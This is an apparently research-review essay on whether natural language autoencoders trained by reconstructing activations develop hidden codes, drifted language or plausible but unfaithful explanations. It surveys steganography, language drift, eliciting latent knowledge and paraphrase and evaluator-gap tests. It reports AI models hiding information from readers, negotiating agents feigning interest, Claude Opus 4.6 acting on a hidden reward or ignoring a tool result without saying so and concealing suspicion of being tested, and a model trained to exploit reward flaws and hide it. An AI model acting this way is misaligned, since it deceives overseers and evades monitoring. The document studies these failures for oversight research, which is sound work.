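Small neural networks had done several of these things before anyone built an NLA. The clearest case of hidden information comes from *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017), which studied a pair of networks, one that turned aerial photographs into street maps and one that turned maps into photographs. Training required the maps to look like real maps, as judged by another network, and required that turning a photograph into a map and back return the original photograph.

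The round trip recovered details that the map didn't visibly show. One photograph had a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map showed that area as solid grey, yet the second network restored every dot. A street map doesn't contain enough information to do this, since many different photographs fit the same map. When Chu and colleagues amplified the map's contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained pattern in regions that had looked empty. Adding noise too weak to see changed the reconstruction almost as much as any amount of noise could, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it.

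The second network had adapted too. Chu and colleagues measured how much they had to alter a map to make this network produce a photograph of their choice. The alteration needed shrank as training went on, so the network became easier to steer with invisible signals.

This is close to the NLA's arrangement, with a map in place of the explanation. The requirement that the map look realistic did not prevent the code, and it probably even led the network to keep the code invisible. But hidden codes are much easier to learn in pictures than in text. A network can change a pixel by a tiny amount, and training can calculate exactly how that change affects the final error. Text consists of separate tokens, so reinforcement learning has to sample different words from the verbalizer and score the results. The experiment shows that a round-trip reward can produce hidden codes, but not how easily one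 would arise in text.

Language experiments from the same period showed drift rather than concealment. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide up books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 human dialogues, then practised against each other for points. When both agents kept learning, their language diverged from human language. To prevent this, the researchers froze one agent and gave the other one update on human dialogues after every four updates of reinforcement learning. They gave no measurements of the version in which both agents learned, so the paper offers only anecdotal evidence of drift.

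Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured language drift in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*. One agent translated French into English, and another translated that English into German. After both had learned from human translations, Lee and colleagues trained them together, rewarding the first agent according to the probability the second agent assigned to the correct German sentence. They did not reward the first agent for the quality of its English.

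They scored translations by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. One English message about an old man looking at a table had no word for "man" and repeated "table" at the end, but the German agent still wrote "mann". One model had come to use "punk" to mean "child". It did this in 15 of the 35 development examples where the human English had "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

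"Punk" is a real example of what the imaginary "teapot" illustrated. Two networks that began with ordinary English, with no incentive to hide anything, replaced the meaning of a common word. The argument that neither half gains by changing first evidently doesn't rule this out. In an untidy learning process, the writer sometimes produces the wrong word, and once the reader learns to handle it, the mistake is no longer penalised.

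The same experiment also provides some support for the other side. When Lee and colleagues kept the English agent fixed and trained only the German one, the German score still rose to 22.37, so most of the improvement did not require drift. Adding a reward for fluency made the English grammatical again but didn't fully preserve its meaning. In the example about the old man, the message became almost normal English but left out that his jacket was black. A further reward for matching the picture that the sentence described brought the colour back. With both rewards added, the German score reached about 28, higher than when the English had drifted freely. The agents therefore fell easily into a private language even though it wasn't the best way to earn the original reward. The networks were also very small, with a far weaker tendency to produce normal English than a current language model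 has.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) used a picture game to show that even fluent and true sentences can acquire a private meaning. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick that scene from the description. When the speaker could use any symbols, it and its own listener succeeded 98% of the time on difficult pairs, but people succeeded 50% of the time, which is chance. When the speaker started from a captioning model and received only the game's reward, it produced strings such as "camping camping".

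In one version, the speaker only chose among captions that people had written for the correct picture, so every message was good English and true. When the reward could change only the choice of caption, the trained listener succeeded 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When it could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the trained listener rose to 96% and human listeners fell to 88%. In one case the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. People had to guess, but the trained listener picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the sentence had come to mean something more specific, such as that the hat was yellow, or that the picture was slightly darker.

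The loss for people was only four points, but it matters because no check of the text would have found it. Every caption would pass a grammar check and a fact-check. The problem appears only when someone other than the trained partner has to use the message.

Lewis and colleagues also found that their negotiating agents would sometimes pretend to want an item that was worthless to them, so that they could later give it up as a concession. Nobody had programmed this tactic. The agents' claims were false, but they were in clear English rather than a code, and the other party understood them in the ordinary way.

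### The convenient story

A false explanation in clear English is most dangerous when it matches what the judge expects. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine how training could produce such explanations in a model that internally represents the truth. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes a camera's view of the vault and a proposed plan, and predicts what the camera will show after the plan is carried out. Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, although a person watching the footage would think the diamond was safe.

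The developers therefore train a reporter to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. They can only train it on cases that people understand well enough to label. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result:

- The *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's state that correspond to human concepts such as "diamond" and "in the vault", and reports what they imply.
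- The *human simulator* takes the plan and the predicted footage, works out what a person would conclude from them, and reports that.

If people label every training case correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and receive the same score, and any labelling mistakes give the simulator a higher score. Their answers differ clearly only when the predictor has information that people could not have noticed, and those are the cases where a reporter is needed.

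Whether training finds the translator or the simulator may depend on which is simpler. The translator may be simpler because it needs only a dictionary from the model's concepts to ours, whereas the simulator needs all of our concepts, the relations between them, and a method for drawing conclusions from what a person can see. A penalty on complexity should then favour the translator, which answers honestly.

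The simulator's complexity, *S*, depends only on people, so it stays the same as the AI grows. The translator's complexity, *T*(*n*), depends on the predictor's size *n* and on how much its concepts differ from ours. If the predictor represents the world as people and rooms, the translator is short. If it represents the world as atoms or physical fields, the translator may need an enormous definition of "how many people are in the room". *T*(*n*) may be less than *S* for a small predictor, but there is no obvious reason it couldn't exceed *S* as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physics example isn't very realistic, but they use it to show that a preference for short rules doesn't guarantee a translator.

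They are more hopeful about limiting computation. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can reuse the result, while the simulator has to infer the answer from the footage for every question. But this advantage exists only if the training questions are hard enough. If imitating a person's reasoning on those questions takes little computation, the simulator again needs only a fixed amount of computation, and a translator that has to consult trillions of internal variables may be slower.

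Training on human text has already taught a language model much of what *S* requires. The argument from simplicity therefore depends less on the length of the two rules than on which ability the model already has in a more usable form, and this could vary with the kind of question.

Better labels help, but they don't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and a human operator secretly uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that nobody tampered with it. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that imitates the observer will be wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all hundred will be right. That second reporter will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

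Contrary to a common reply, making a model honest while it is weak may not ensure that small updates keep it honest. Alignment Research Center considered a version of this proposal in which a series of reporters follows a gradually improving predictor. If the predictor acquires a new way of representing the world, an honest reporter needs a whole new translation for it, even if it contributes little to the predictions at first. It may be easier to keep the old translation and use human simulation for everything new. The reporter would then be honest about some of the model's knowledge and give conventional answers about the rest, and its record on the older questions would make it look more trustworthy than it was.

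Confessions are the most directly exposed to this problem, because a judge scores them. A counterfactual explanation scored against the model's measured answer is less exposed, because a plausible reason gets no reward if changing the hint has no effect. The NLA's reward involves no judge, but a good guess about what the source text suggests will often help the reconstructor. The verbalizer could therefore get much of its reward by describing what a reader would infer from the text, whether or not the model inferred it.

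None of this shows that human simulation is likely. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method as soon as they find one plausible situation in which it fails. They thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would go on to answer hard ones honestly. Their argument shows that this training doesn't guarantee honest answers, but we need experiments to find out how often it fails.

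### Predictions that could separate the two sides

The argument that truth is the easiest route and the arguments against it both imply that the reward will rise during training, and both allow for mistakes in a trained explanation. They differ on what happens when someone changes the explanation's text, gives it to a different reader, or finds a case where the judge is wrong.

| Worry | What it predicts | What the simplest-route argument predicts |
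|---|---|---|
| Messages in the wording | A paraphrase with the same meaning makes the reconstruction worse, and the loss grows with training | A paraphrase costs little at any stage |
| Messages in uncheckable details | Replacing a false detail with another false one makes the reconstruction worse | False details carry little that the reconstructor uses |
| Shared habits | The trained partner gains from the text while other readers gain less or lose | Other readers gain along with the partner |
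| Nonsense | The text becomes less readable as the reward rises, unless a separate constraint prevents it | Ordinary language remains the easiest way to earn the reward |
| Convenient stories | When the truth and the judge's expectation differ, the explanation follows the expectation, even if the model represents the truth | The explanation follows the truth whenever the model represents it in a usable form |

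Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. Paraphrasing an explanation can remove real meaning as well as any code, so a small drop in reconstruction is weak evidence of a code by itself. A false detail can also affect the reconstruction because it carries some correct information. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty still identifies the dynasty.

Comparing the trained reconstructor's score with an independent one's helps here. Dingeto calls the difference the "evaluator gap". A large gap suggests that the trained pair has developed its own conventions, provided that the independent reader is otherwise equally capable. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, because if the independent reader is another copy of the same model, it may share the associations that both halves of the pair had before training and so understand wording that misleads people. The picture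 game avoided this problem by using human listeners.

These worries all concern optimisation pressure, so a short training run that ends with clear and truthful text doesn't refute them. But a critic who answers every good result by predicting trouble under more pressure is making an untestable claim. The trend over training is more informative than any single result. If the evaluator gap and the loss from paraphrasing stay flat while the reward keeps rising, the argument that training produces codes gets weaker with each step.

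For convenient stories, even the trend can mislead, because a human simulator and a direct translator improve together on every question the judge can answer. The useful cases are those where the experimenter knows the truth, the judge would guess wrong, and the model's activations show that it had the right answer. These cases are hard to build, and people can build them only for facts they already know how to measure.

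## How explanations are trained by reconstructing activations

NLA descriptions come closest to the situation critics worry about, because the model that writes them and the model that reads them are trained together, and the reward includes no check on what the words mean. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their training procedure in detail, so we can see what puts pressure on the text and what counteracts it.

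### One round of training

Besides the verbalizer and the reconstructor, the method uses a frozen copy of the original model, called the target. A round of training goes like this:

1. The target reads a passage, and the researchers record its activation *h* at one layer and one position.
2. They insert *h* into the verbalizer's prompt, and the verbalizer writes several alternative descriptions.
3. The reconstructor reads each description *z*, without seeing *h* or the passage, and produces its own list of numbers, *ĥ*.
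4. The squared distance between *h* and *ĥ* determines the description's score.
5. The reconstructor's weights change to bring *ĥ* closer to *h*, and the verbalizer's weights change to make the better descriptions more likely.

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before its first layer. The verbalizer's prompt asks for four or five snippets of text about a vector, with a placeholder token where the vector belongs. The researchers replace the placeholder's numbers with the activation *h*, multiplied by a constant, so the model receives the activation in place of a word.

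The reconstructor is the same network cut off at the layer that *h* came from. It processes the description inside a fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last token into *ĥ*. Because this activation comes from processing a description, whereas *h* comes from processing the original passage, as Šekrst and Geld point out, the learned map has to correct for this difference.

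Training minimises the average squared error,

*L* = E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where E is the average over activations and over the descriptions sampled for them. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1. They report the quality of reconstruction as

FVE = 1 − *L* / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

where *h̄* is the average activation. If guessing *h̄* every time gave an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's error was 0.15, the FVE would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A fact counts towards this figure according to how far it moves the numbers. One that decides the model's answer but hardly changes the activation could be missing from a description with an excellent score.

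The researchers trained the reconstructor by ordinary regression to predict the real *h* from the description. They trained the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, with a basic reward of −‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². For the open models, they used GRPO, the algorithm from Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, and each group consisted of descriptions of the same activation.

The verbalizer and reconstructor update at the same time, but the verbalizer's update treats the reconstructor as a fixed scorer. A new code shared by the two would therefore have to develop over many steps rather than in a single one, as "punk" presumably did for the translation agents.

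Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used minus the logarithm of the error as the reward. They took the logarithm because a few unusual activations in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, produced enormous errors, a problem that rescaling the activations later removed. Informal experiments suggested that dropping the logarithm would slow training somewhat but produce substantially better-written descriptions at the same FVE.

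### The warm start

A plain copy of the target, used as the verbalizer, responds with nonsense because it has never received a mid-network activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised fine-tuning. They cut passages off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" there. Claude lists the four or five features that would matter most for predicting the next words.

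One passage about Korean court politics in 1519 breaks off mid-name, at "Annals of the Jos". In its summary, Claude notes that the dynasty's name must be completed, the story is moving on to the next day's cabinet meeting, and the style is that of a formal chronicle. The verbalizer learns to write such a summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. This training typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

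Claude sees the passage but not the activation, so its summary is an educated guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues admit that the prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary documents, because in a chat Claude might start second-guessing the assistant's personality. In terms of the diamond-vault problem, the warm start trains something close to a human simulator, which reports what an intelligent reader of the passage would suppose. If the target's activation encodes something that such a reader would not guess, the verbalizer has to learn to report it mainly from reinforcement learning.

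Reinforcement learning can remove some of what the verbalizer learned during the warm start. In an outside experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, researchers ended every warm-start summary with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence every time, but stopped doing so within 100 iterations of reinforcement learning. This makes sense, because a sentence that is the same for every activation doesn't help the reconstructor distinguish one activation from another.

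The general form of the text changes less during training. The Claude NLAs kept the short paragraphs and bold headings of Claude's summaries throughout. In another quick experiment on Qwen, the warm start trained the verbalizer to quote the last 64 tokens of the passage instead of summarising it. Its FVE started at 0.19, against 0.35 for the usual method, but reinforcement learning raised the two to 0.67 and 0.70. Two very different kinds of text therefore scored almost equally well, since the verbalizer trained to quote wrote loose imitations of the source while the usual one wrote descriptions. This fits the argument that training stays near its starting point, but it also means that people chose the descriptive form before the reward had any influence.

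For the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, reinforcement learning raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8. The FVE grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each tenfold increase in steps would add about the same amount. In an outside replication, ceselder's *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, the FVE was 0.53 at the start of reinforcement learning and levelled off at about 0.78 after 800 steps.

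### What the KL penalty costs a code

A KL penalty applies throughout reinforcement learning. Šekrst and Geld describe it as a trade-off between the reward and the writing style the verbalizer had after the warm start, but they also write that it prevents descriptions that only the reconstructor can use. The mathematics supports the trade-off description better than the claim about prevention.

Let *p*₀(*z*) be the probability that the verbalizer writes *z* at the start of reinforcement learning, *p*(*z*) its probability later on, and *r*(*z*) the reward. Training with the penalty tries to maximise

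E[*r*(*z*)] − *β* E[log(*p*(*z*)/*p*₀(*z*))]

where both averages are over descriptions that the current verbalizer writes, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. At the best possible *p*, moving a little probability from one description to another can't improve the total. This requires *r*(*z*) − *β* log(*p*(*z*)/*p*₀(*z*)) to be the same for every description, and rearranging gives

*p*(*z*) ∝ *p*₀(*z*) · exp(*r*(*z*)/*β*)

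*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the full derivation, which holds for any reward. To compare two descriptions, we multiply their starting odds by exp(difference in reward/*β*). The same form appears in *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators that exploit their rewards.

Suppose *β* is 0.1, and the verbalizer can convey something with either a plain phrase or a coded one that starts out *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, times rarer. If the code's reward is 1.0 higher, its odds increase by a factor of exp(1.0/0.1) = *e*¹⁰, which makes the two phrases equally likely, and any larger advantage makes the code more common. If its reward is only 0.2 higher, its odds increase by a factor of *e*², about 7.4, and it remains about 3,000 times rarer.

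Suppose the reward is minus the natural logarithm of the squared error, and the plain phrase gives an FVE of 0.70. An extra reward of 0.2 then corresponds to an FVE of about 0.75, and an extra 1.0 to about 0.89. The code would have to improve the reconstruction a great deal to match the plain phrase's reward after the penalty. But the penalty only discourages codes, and its strength depends on *β*. At *β* = 0.02, the extra 0.2 would be enough for the code to match the plain phrase.

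Some codes also start with little or no disadvantage. If the verbalizer is equally likely to write "big" or "large" before training, and "large" earns 0.2 more reward, "large" ends up 7.4 times as common. Rare codes can also add up. If 3,000 different coded phrases each earned the extra 0.2, together they would be about as likely as the plain one.

The penalty does not distinguish true statements from equally fluent false ones. If "the speaker is a merchant" and "the speaker is a farmer" were equally likely at the start, only the reconstruction score would favor one over the other. The formula also assumes a fixed reward, but the reconstructor in an NLA keeps learning, so a phrase that adds no reward now may add some later.

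### What the descriptions gained

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five prediction tasks with known answers to test whether descriptions became more informative. In one, the target model reads roughly thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks either the correct option every time or a wrong one every time, and the description has to reveal which. Scores on all five tasks improved during training for NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

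Some improvements were small. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA rose only from 83% to 86%, so reinforcement learning added little to what the descriptions already conveyed. The activation may not have contained the rest of the information, or that information may have been hard to put into words. The Opus NLA had the lowest FVE of the three but did best on four of the five tasks. This is hard to interpret because the models differ, but an NLA with a higher FVE than another model's clearly won't always give more useful descriptions.

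Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all these tasks, so the tasks compare stages of training but don't show that descriptions reveal anything the text does not. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, chose harder cases for Qwen3-8B, a small open model: a blog author's age, a book's period, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen for each fact in 32 different phrasings, giving it either the document or NLA descriptions of a few activations from it. With almost every phrasing, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions. Qwen seems to represent such facts without being able to report them when asked, though the verbalizer may have done some of the inference. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the documents alone, so the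 same test would show less in a stronger model.

Bazzani and Mossing also tracked their evaluations over 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, averaging over 12 runs. Every evaluation improved a lot in the first 100 iterations. After that, descriptions kept getting better at revealing a word that a model had been trained to conceal, but they got worse at conveying a book's period and at naming a plausible technique behind a mathematical answer. The reconstruction reward was still rising, possibly because descriptions have limited space and the details that replaced this information helped reconstruction more.

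One of their tests measures faithfulness more directly than the task with the black squares, which is about the text. Qwen answers a question wrongly after seeing a misleading hint, and the NLA description has to show whether the hint caused the error. The researchers check this by removing the hint. Performance on this test stopped improving after the first 100 iterations, and none of their changes to the NLA helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. If so, no amount of training for reconstruction would add that information to the descriptions.

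### Editing a description to change behaviour

Researchers can also use the reconstructor for a causal test, by turning an edited description into a change to the target's activation. For the couplet about the carrot, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description at the end of the first line, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They reconstructed an activation from each version, subtracted one from the other, and added the difference to Opus 4.6's activation at that position only.

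When the added vector was at least half as long as the original activation, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". The most common endings became "mouse" and "house", but the intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse" when the researchers used the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

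This shows that the words in the description can affect the rhyme through the reconstructor. It is weaker evidence that Opus had already planned "rabbit", since a strong push towards mice might determine the rhyme even if the model had not yet chosen one. The edited text also contained the word "mouse", so the intervention may have just made that word more likely.

A second experiment avoids the problem with the repeated word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a line of code that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, though the NLA descriptions described it as knowing about the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation. Opus then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. The edit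 did not name an odd number, so this result fits better with a change in what the model took the reward to be. But the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public service.

In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492, but Opus reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand and gone back to that answer. A different method, attribution graphs, supported this account. These graphs estimate how internal features affect an output, and they showed that a feature for "ends with 91" was already active on the original question and outweighed the tool's result.

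### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and it may not mention its suspicion. Researchers have no direct record of what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether signs of suspicion in NLA descriptions changed when the belief should change. They took descriptions at 50 random positions in each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as showing suspicion if a grading model found a reference to testing in any of them.

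Suspicion of being tested appeared in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic reported a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in ordinary conversations on its website.

The researchers then added vectors to the model's activations that pushed it towards or away from the idea of being tested. Suspicion in the descriptions rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, such as by turning a chemistry exam question into a message from someone who had just made the compound. Suspicion fell or stayed the same in each case, though several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

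These results agree, but in the comparisons of different prompts, a verbalizer that only described how test-like the text was would give much the same results, whatever the model believed. Changing the activations directly is a better test because the prompt stays the same, though it mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect a signal researchers have added. The rates also aren't probabilities, since they depend on the choice of 50 positions. In a scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed less suspicion than the model had stated openly in its own reasoning.

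### Earlier versions and the verbalizer's own knowledge

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned version of Haiku 3.5. Its developers had trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit those flaws and hide this. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA identified this motive 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any of the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time. Some of the NLAs' descriptions named the Oxford study.

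However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the study. A description that names the study could come partly from that knowledge rather than from the activation. This hardly matters to an investigator who wants to find the motive, but it makes the description weaker evidence of what a particular activation contained.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge an earlier, similar design called a Consistency Lens, which Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt independently proposed in 2023. Slava Chalnev also independently developed nearly the same method and described early results in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*. Chalnev trained a verbalizer and reconstructor on Qwen3-8B, again with a supervised warm start, GRPO and a KL penalty. The reconstructions were specific enough to identify the original activation in a pool of 1,000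 in 95.7% of cases.

Chalnev nevertheless found that the descriptions lost a lot of information. A probe trained on the activations correctly identified a text's sentiment 88.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for another language model reading the descriptions. For multiplication and similar problems with two-digit answers, a probe recovered the first digit every time, but only 52% of the descriptions contained it and none gave the exact answer. Kantamneni, a lead author on the NLA paper, has also said that NLAs struggle with numbers.

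Conversely, a description can contain more than the activation did, which is harder to measure. Chalnev pointed out that a verbalizer that can guess the original problem may solve it while writing the description, and a reader can't tell whether the solution was already in the activation. The reward doesn't distinguish these cases either, because it is high for any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state. Since the reconstructor is a modified copy of the original model, Chalnev expected the verbalizer to have an especially strong incentive to guess the passage the model had read.

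## Whether reconstruction training produces hidden codes or unreadable text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their NLAs for steganography by rewriting explanations from different stages of training, giving the new text to the same reconstructor, and measuring how much the FVE fell.

Three of the rewrites keep the meaning: paraphrasing the text, shuffling its bullet points, and translating it into French. Each lowered FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow as training went on. Translation is probably the harshest, since it replaces almost all of the original wording. A code in the choice between "big" and "large", the kind described in *Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, would be hard to preserve in French, where both words can become "grand". Shuffling would break a code that marked fiction and news by listing the themes in different orders.

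Even if the explanations contain no code, paraphrasing them would probably make reconstruction somewhat worse, because the reconstructor was trained only on one model's explanations. Dingeto found signs of this in the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the reconstructor scored 0.84 from the explanation but only 0.27 from the source passage. The reconstructor's specialisation in explanations may well account for most of the difference, because the passage fully determines the activation and so contains the necessary information. Dingeto attributes only part of the difference to this specialisation.

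Dingeto also repeated the rewriting test on this NLA and added some more destructive changes:

| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrasing it | 89% |
| Masking function words, such as "the" and "of" | 85% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 83% |
| Shuffling all the words | 37% |
| Masking the content words | 4% |

The reconstructor evidently depends much more on the text's meaning than on the verbalizer's phrasing. Keywords alone are not enough, since shuffling individual words hurt reconstruction far more than Anthropic's shuffling of bullet points, which leaves every sentence intact. The 17% lost to synonyms could include a small code, but few synonyms are exact, and slightly wrong words in an unfamiliar style might cause a loss of about this size. Together with the flat trend in Anthropic's runs, these results are fairly good evidence against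 hidden messages in the wording, at least at the amount of training so far.

Two other rewrites lowered the FVE of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLAs much more, and the loss may have grown late in training. One rewrite made the explanation coherent by removing contradictory claims, and the other compressed it to two or three sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not treat this as clear evidence of steganography, because both rewrites delete information and would lower FVE even for an explanation with no hidden code. This argument is convincing for the summary, but it is less obvious why contradictory claims would help the reconstructor.

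The explanation of Jonn Hart's stage name, from Lek and colleagues, suggests one answer. His real surname is Grizzell, but the explanation gives it as Ellis, then Gellell, then Ellzell. A person sees three claims that can't all be true. The reconstructor might use them as evidence that the name is unusual and probably ends in "-ell", which is correct, and a rewrite that kept only one name would lose some of that information. If so, the pair is using a series of assertions as a list of guesses. That would be a mild private convention that people could learn to read. One test would be to delete the same amount of text without resolving any contradictions and see whether the FVE falls as far.

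### Garbled runs and declining prose

Some early runs that skipped the warm start degenerated into garbled text while the FVE kept rising, which confirms in practice the worry that the reward doesn't require English. Šekrst and Geld imagine that a fully developed code of this kind might look like "bagh kel kel 35;; ibid spl baf".

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that enough optimisation pressure would probably lead to steganography even with the warm start, though they have not observed it. They use "steganography" there to mean strings of tokens that only the reconstructor can interpret, which is closer to gibberish than to a message hidden in ordinary prose. They don't say how much pressure would be enough, so it is hard to know what evidence would count against the prediction.

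The writing quality of the explanations fell slowly but steadily during training. This did not surprise the researchers, since they never rewarded good writing. The KL penalty presumably slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Lek and colleagues found the same thing when they retrained NLAs for three open models, Qwen, Gemma and Apertus. A judge model read each explanation without its source and counted distinct defects, such as unfinished sentences, contradictions and needless repetition. In the second half of training, explanations averaged 0.71 to 1.00 more defects than they had after the warm start. Explanations from the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models had about two defects each, and those from the Qwen NLA had the most, at 2.45.

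The explanations that Bazzani and Mossing print from the end of their 500 iterations of reinforcement learning are still far from gibberish. One is about a Korean language event that offers Cornell gift cards as a prize, and it includes the phrase "promoting Korean language club at Loyola Chicago". The phrase omits articles and names the wrong university, but it is easy to follow. The explanation then repeats the last words of the passage, slightly misquoted as "the awareness of", in four different invented quotations. Nobody would repeat the words this way for a human reader, but the repetition makes sense if the last few words matter a great deal to the activation.

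Training therefore does push the text toward nonsense, as critics predicted, but so far the change is small as long as training begins with a warm start. Better reconstruction doesn't require all of this change, since dropping the logarithm from the reward seemed to improve the writing at the same FVE.

Text can also be readable without describing the activation. A verbalizer could copy the passage, and the reconstructor could recompute the activation from the copy. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' explanations sometimes quote whole sentences, but at fewer than 500 tokens they are too short to reproduce the longer contexts that many of the activations come from.

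Bazzani and Mossing found more copying when they gave the verbalizer 12 neighbouring activations instead of one. Its explanations then shared an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens with the passage, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. They also trained a reconstructor on just the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The NLA reached about 0.8, so copying could earn most of the reward. Judging by their other evaluations, Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem at present. But a copied passage would pass any check of its grammar or accuracy without describing how the model interpreted it.

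### Private codes in an artificial world

Rewriting an explanation can reveal only codes that depend on its wording. To look for codes in the content, Dingeto used artificial stories to build a setting with an exact record of what each activation could contain.

A program writes each story from a template with slots for a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending. It fills each slot with a random word from a list of 8 to 20 and adds filler sentences. An eight-layer model, whose activations have only 256 numbers, learned from 120,000 examples to continue these stories. Dingeto then took its activations at a point where the story has mentioned the name, place and object but not the activity or ending. The activations can't contain information about those two, because the program chose them at random and they come later in the text. A second version of the experiment used marketplace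 scenes, with a customer, a shop, an item, a payment and an outcome.

The verbalizer and reconstructor were language models with about half a billion weights. They first learned from correct descriptions of whole stories. Training then alternated between fitting the reconstructor to the verbalizer's descriptions and training the verbalizer on its own highest-scoring descriptions.

In one story, Mia is in a forest and has a compass. The trained verbalizer wrote that she was at the market with a mirror, and that she would paint and then find a shell. The reconstruction from this text scored 0.94. Dingeto changed the words one at a time to see which ones the reconstruction depended on. Changing "market" lowered the score by 0.10, "mirror" by 0.11 and "paint" by 0.14, although all three were false. Changing "Mia", the only true detail, lowered it by 0.01. The activation can't contain what Mia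 does next, so "paint" must have carried other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

For each slot, Dingeto compared how often the reconstruction depended on the verbalizer's word with how often the word was true. If the reconstruction depends on the word in 80% of stories and the word is true in 20%, the gap is 0.60, and the reconstruction must depend on a false word in at least 60% of stories. All five standard runs, three with stories and two with marketplace scenes, developed codes, with gaps of 0.30 to 0.80. In the marketplace version, one of the codes was in a slot whose value the activation could not contain.

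To tell private codes from near misses, such as naming the wrong king from the right dynasty, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with an independent one that had never seen this verbalizer's text. In the coded slots, the share of words that the reconstruction depended on fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23. True words kept their influence, which matters because a generally worse reconstructor would have responded less to them too. The independent reconstructor's overall score was 0.17 to 0.38 lower, a difference called the evaluator gap.

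To test whether the trained pair had only become used to particular sentences, Dingeto trained another independent reconstructor on descriptions that kept the slot words but changed the phrasing and the order of the slots. The results agreed with the first swap to within about 0.05.

### A code that survives paraphrase

Suppose, to simplify Mia's story, that the pair uses "market" to mean any forest. A paraphrase might say that Mia is in a bazaar with a looking-glass, and a French translation might say that she is "au marché" with "un miroir". The reconstructor is a language model, and it probably represents "market", "bazaar" and "marché" in similar ways, so what it learned about "market" should largely carry over to the other two words. It therefore still rebuilds a forest from each version, the score hardly changes, and the pair passes the test.

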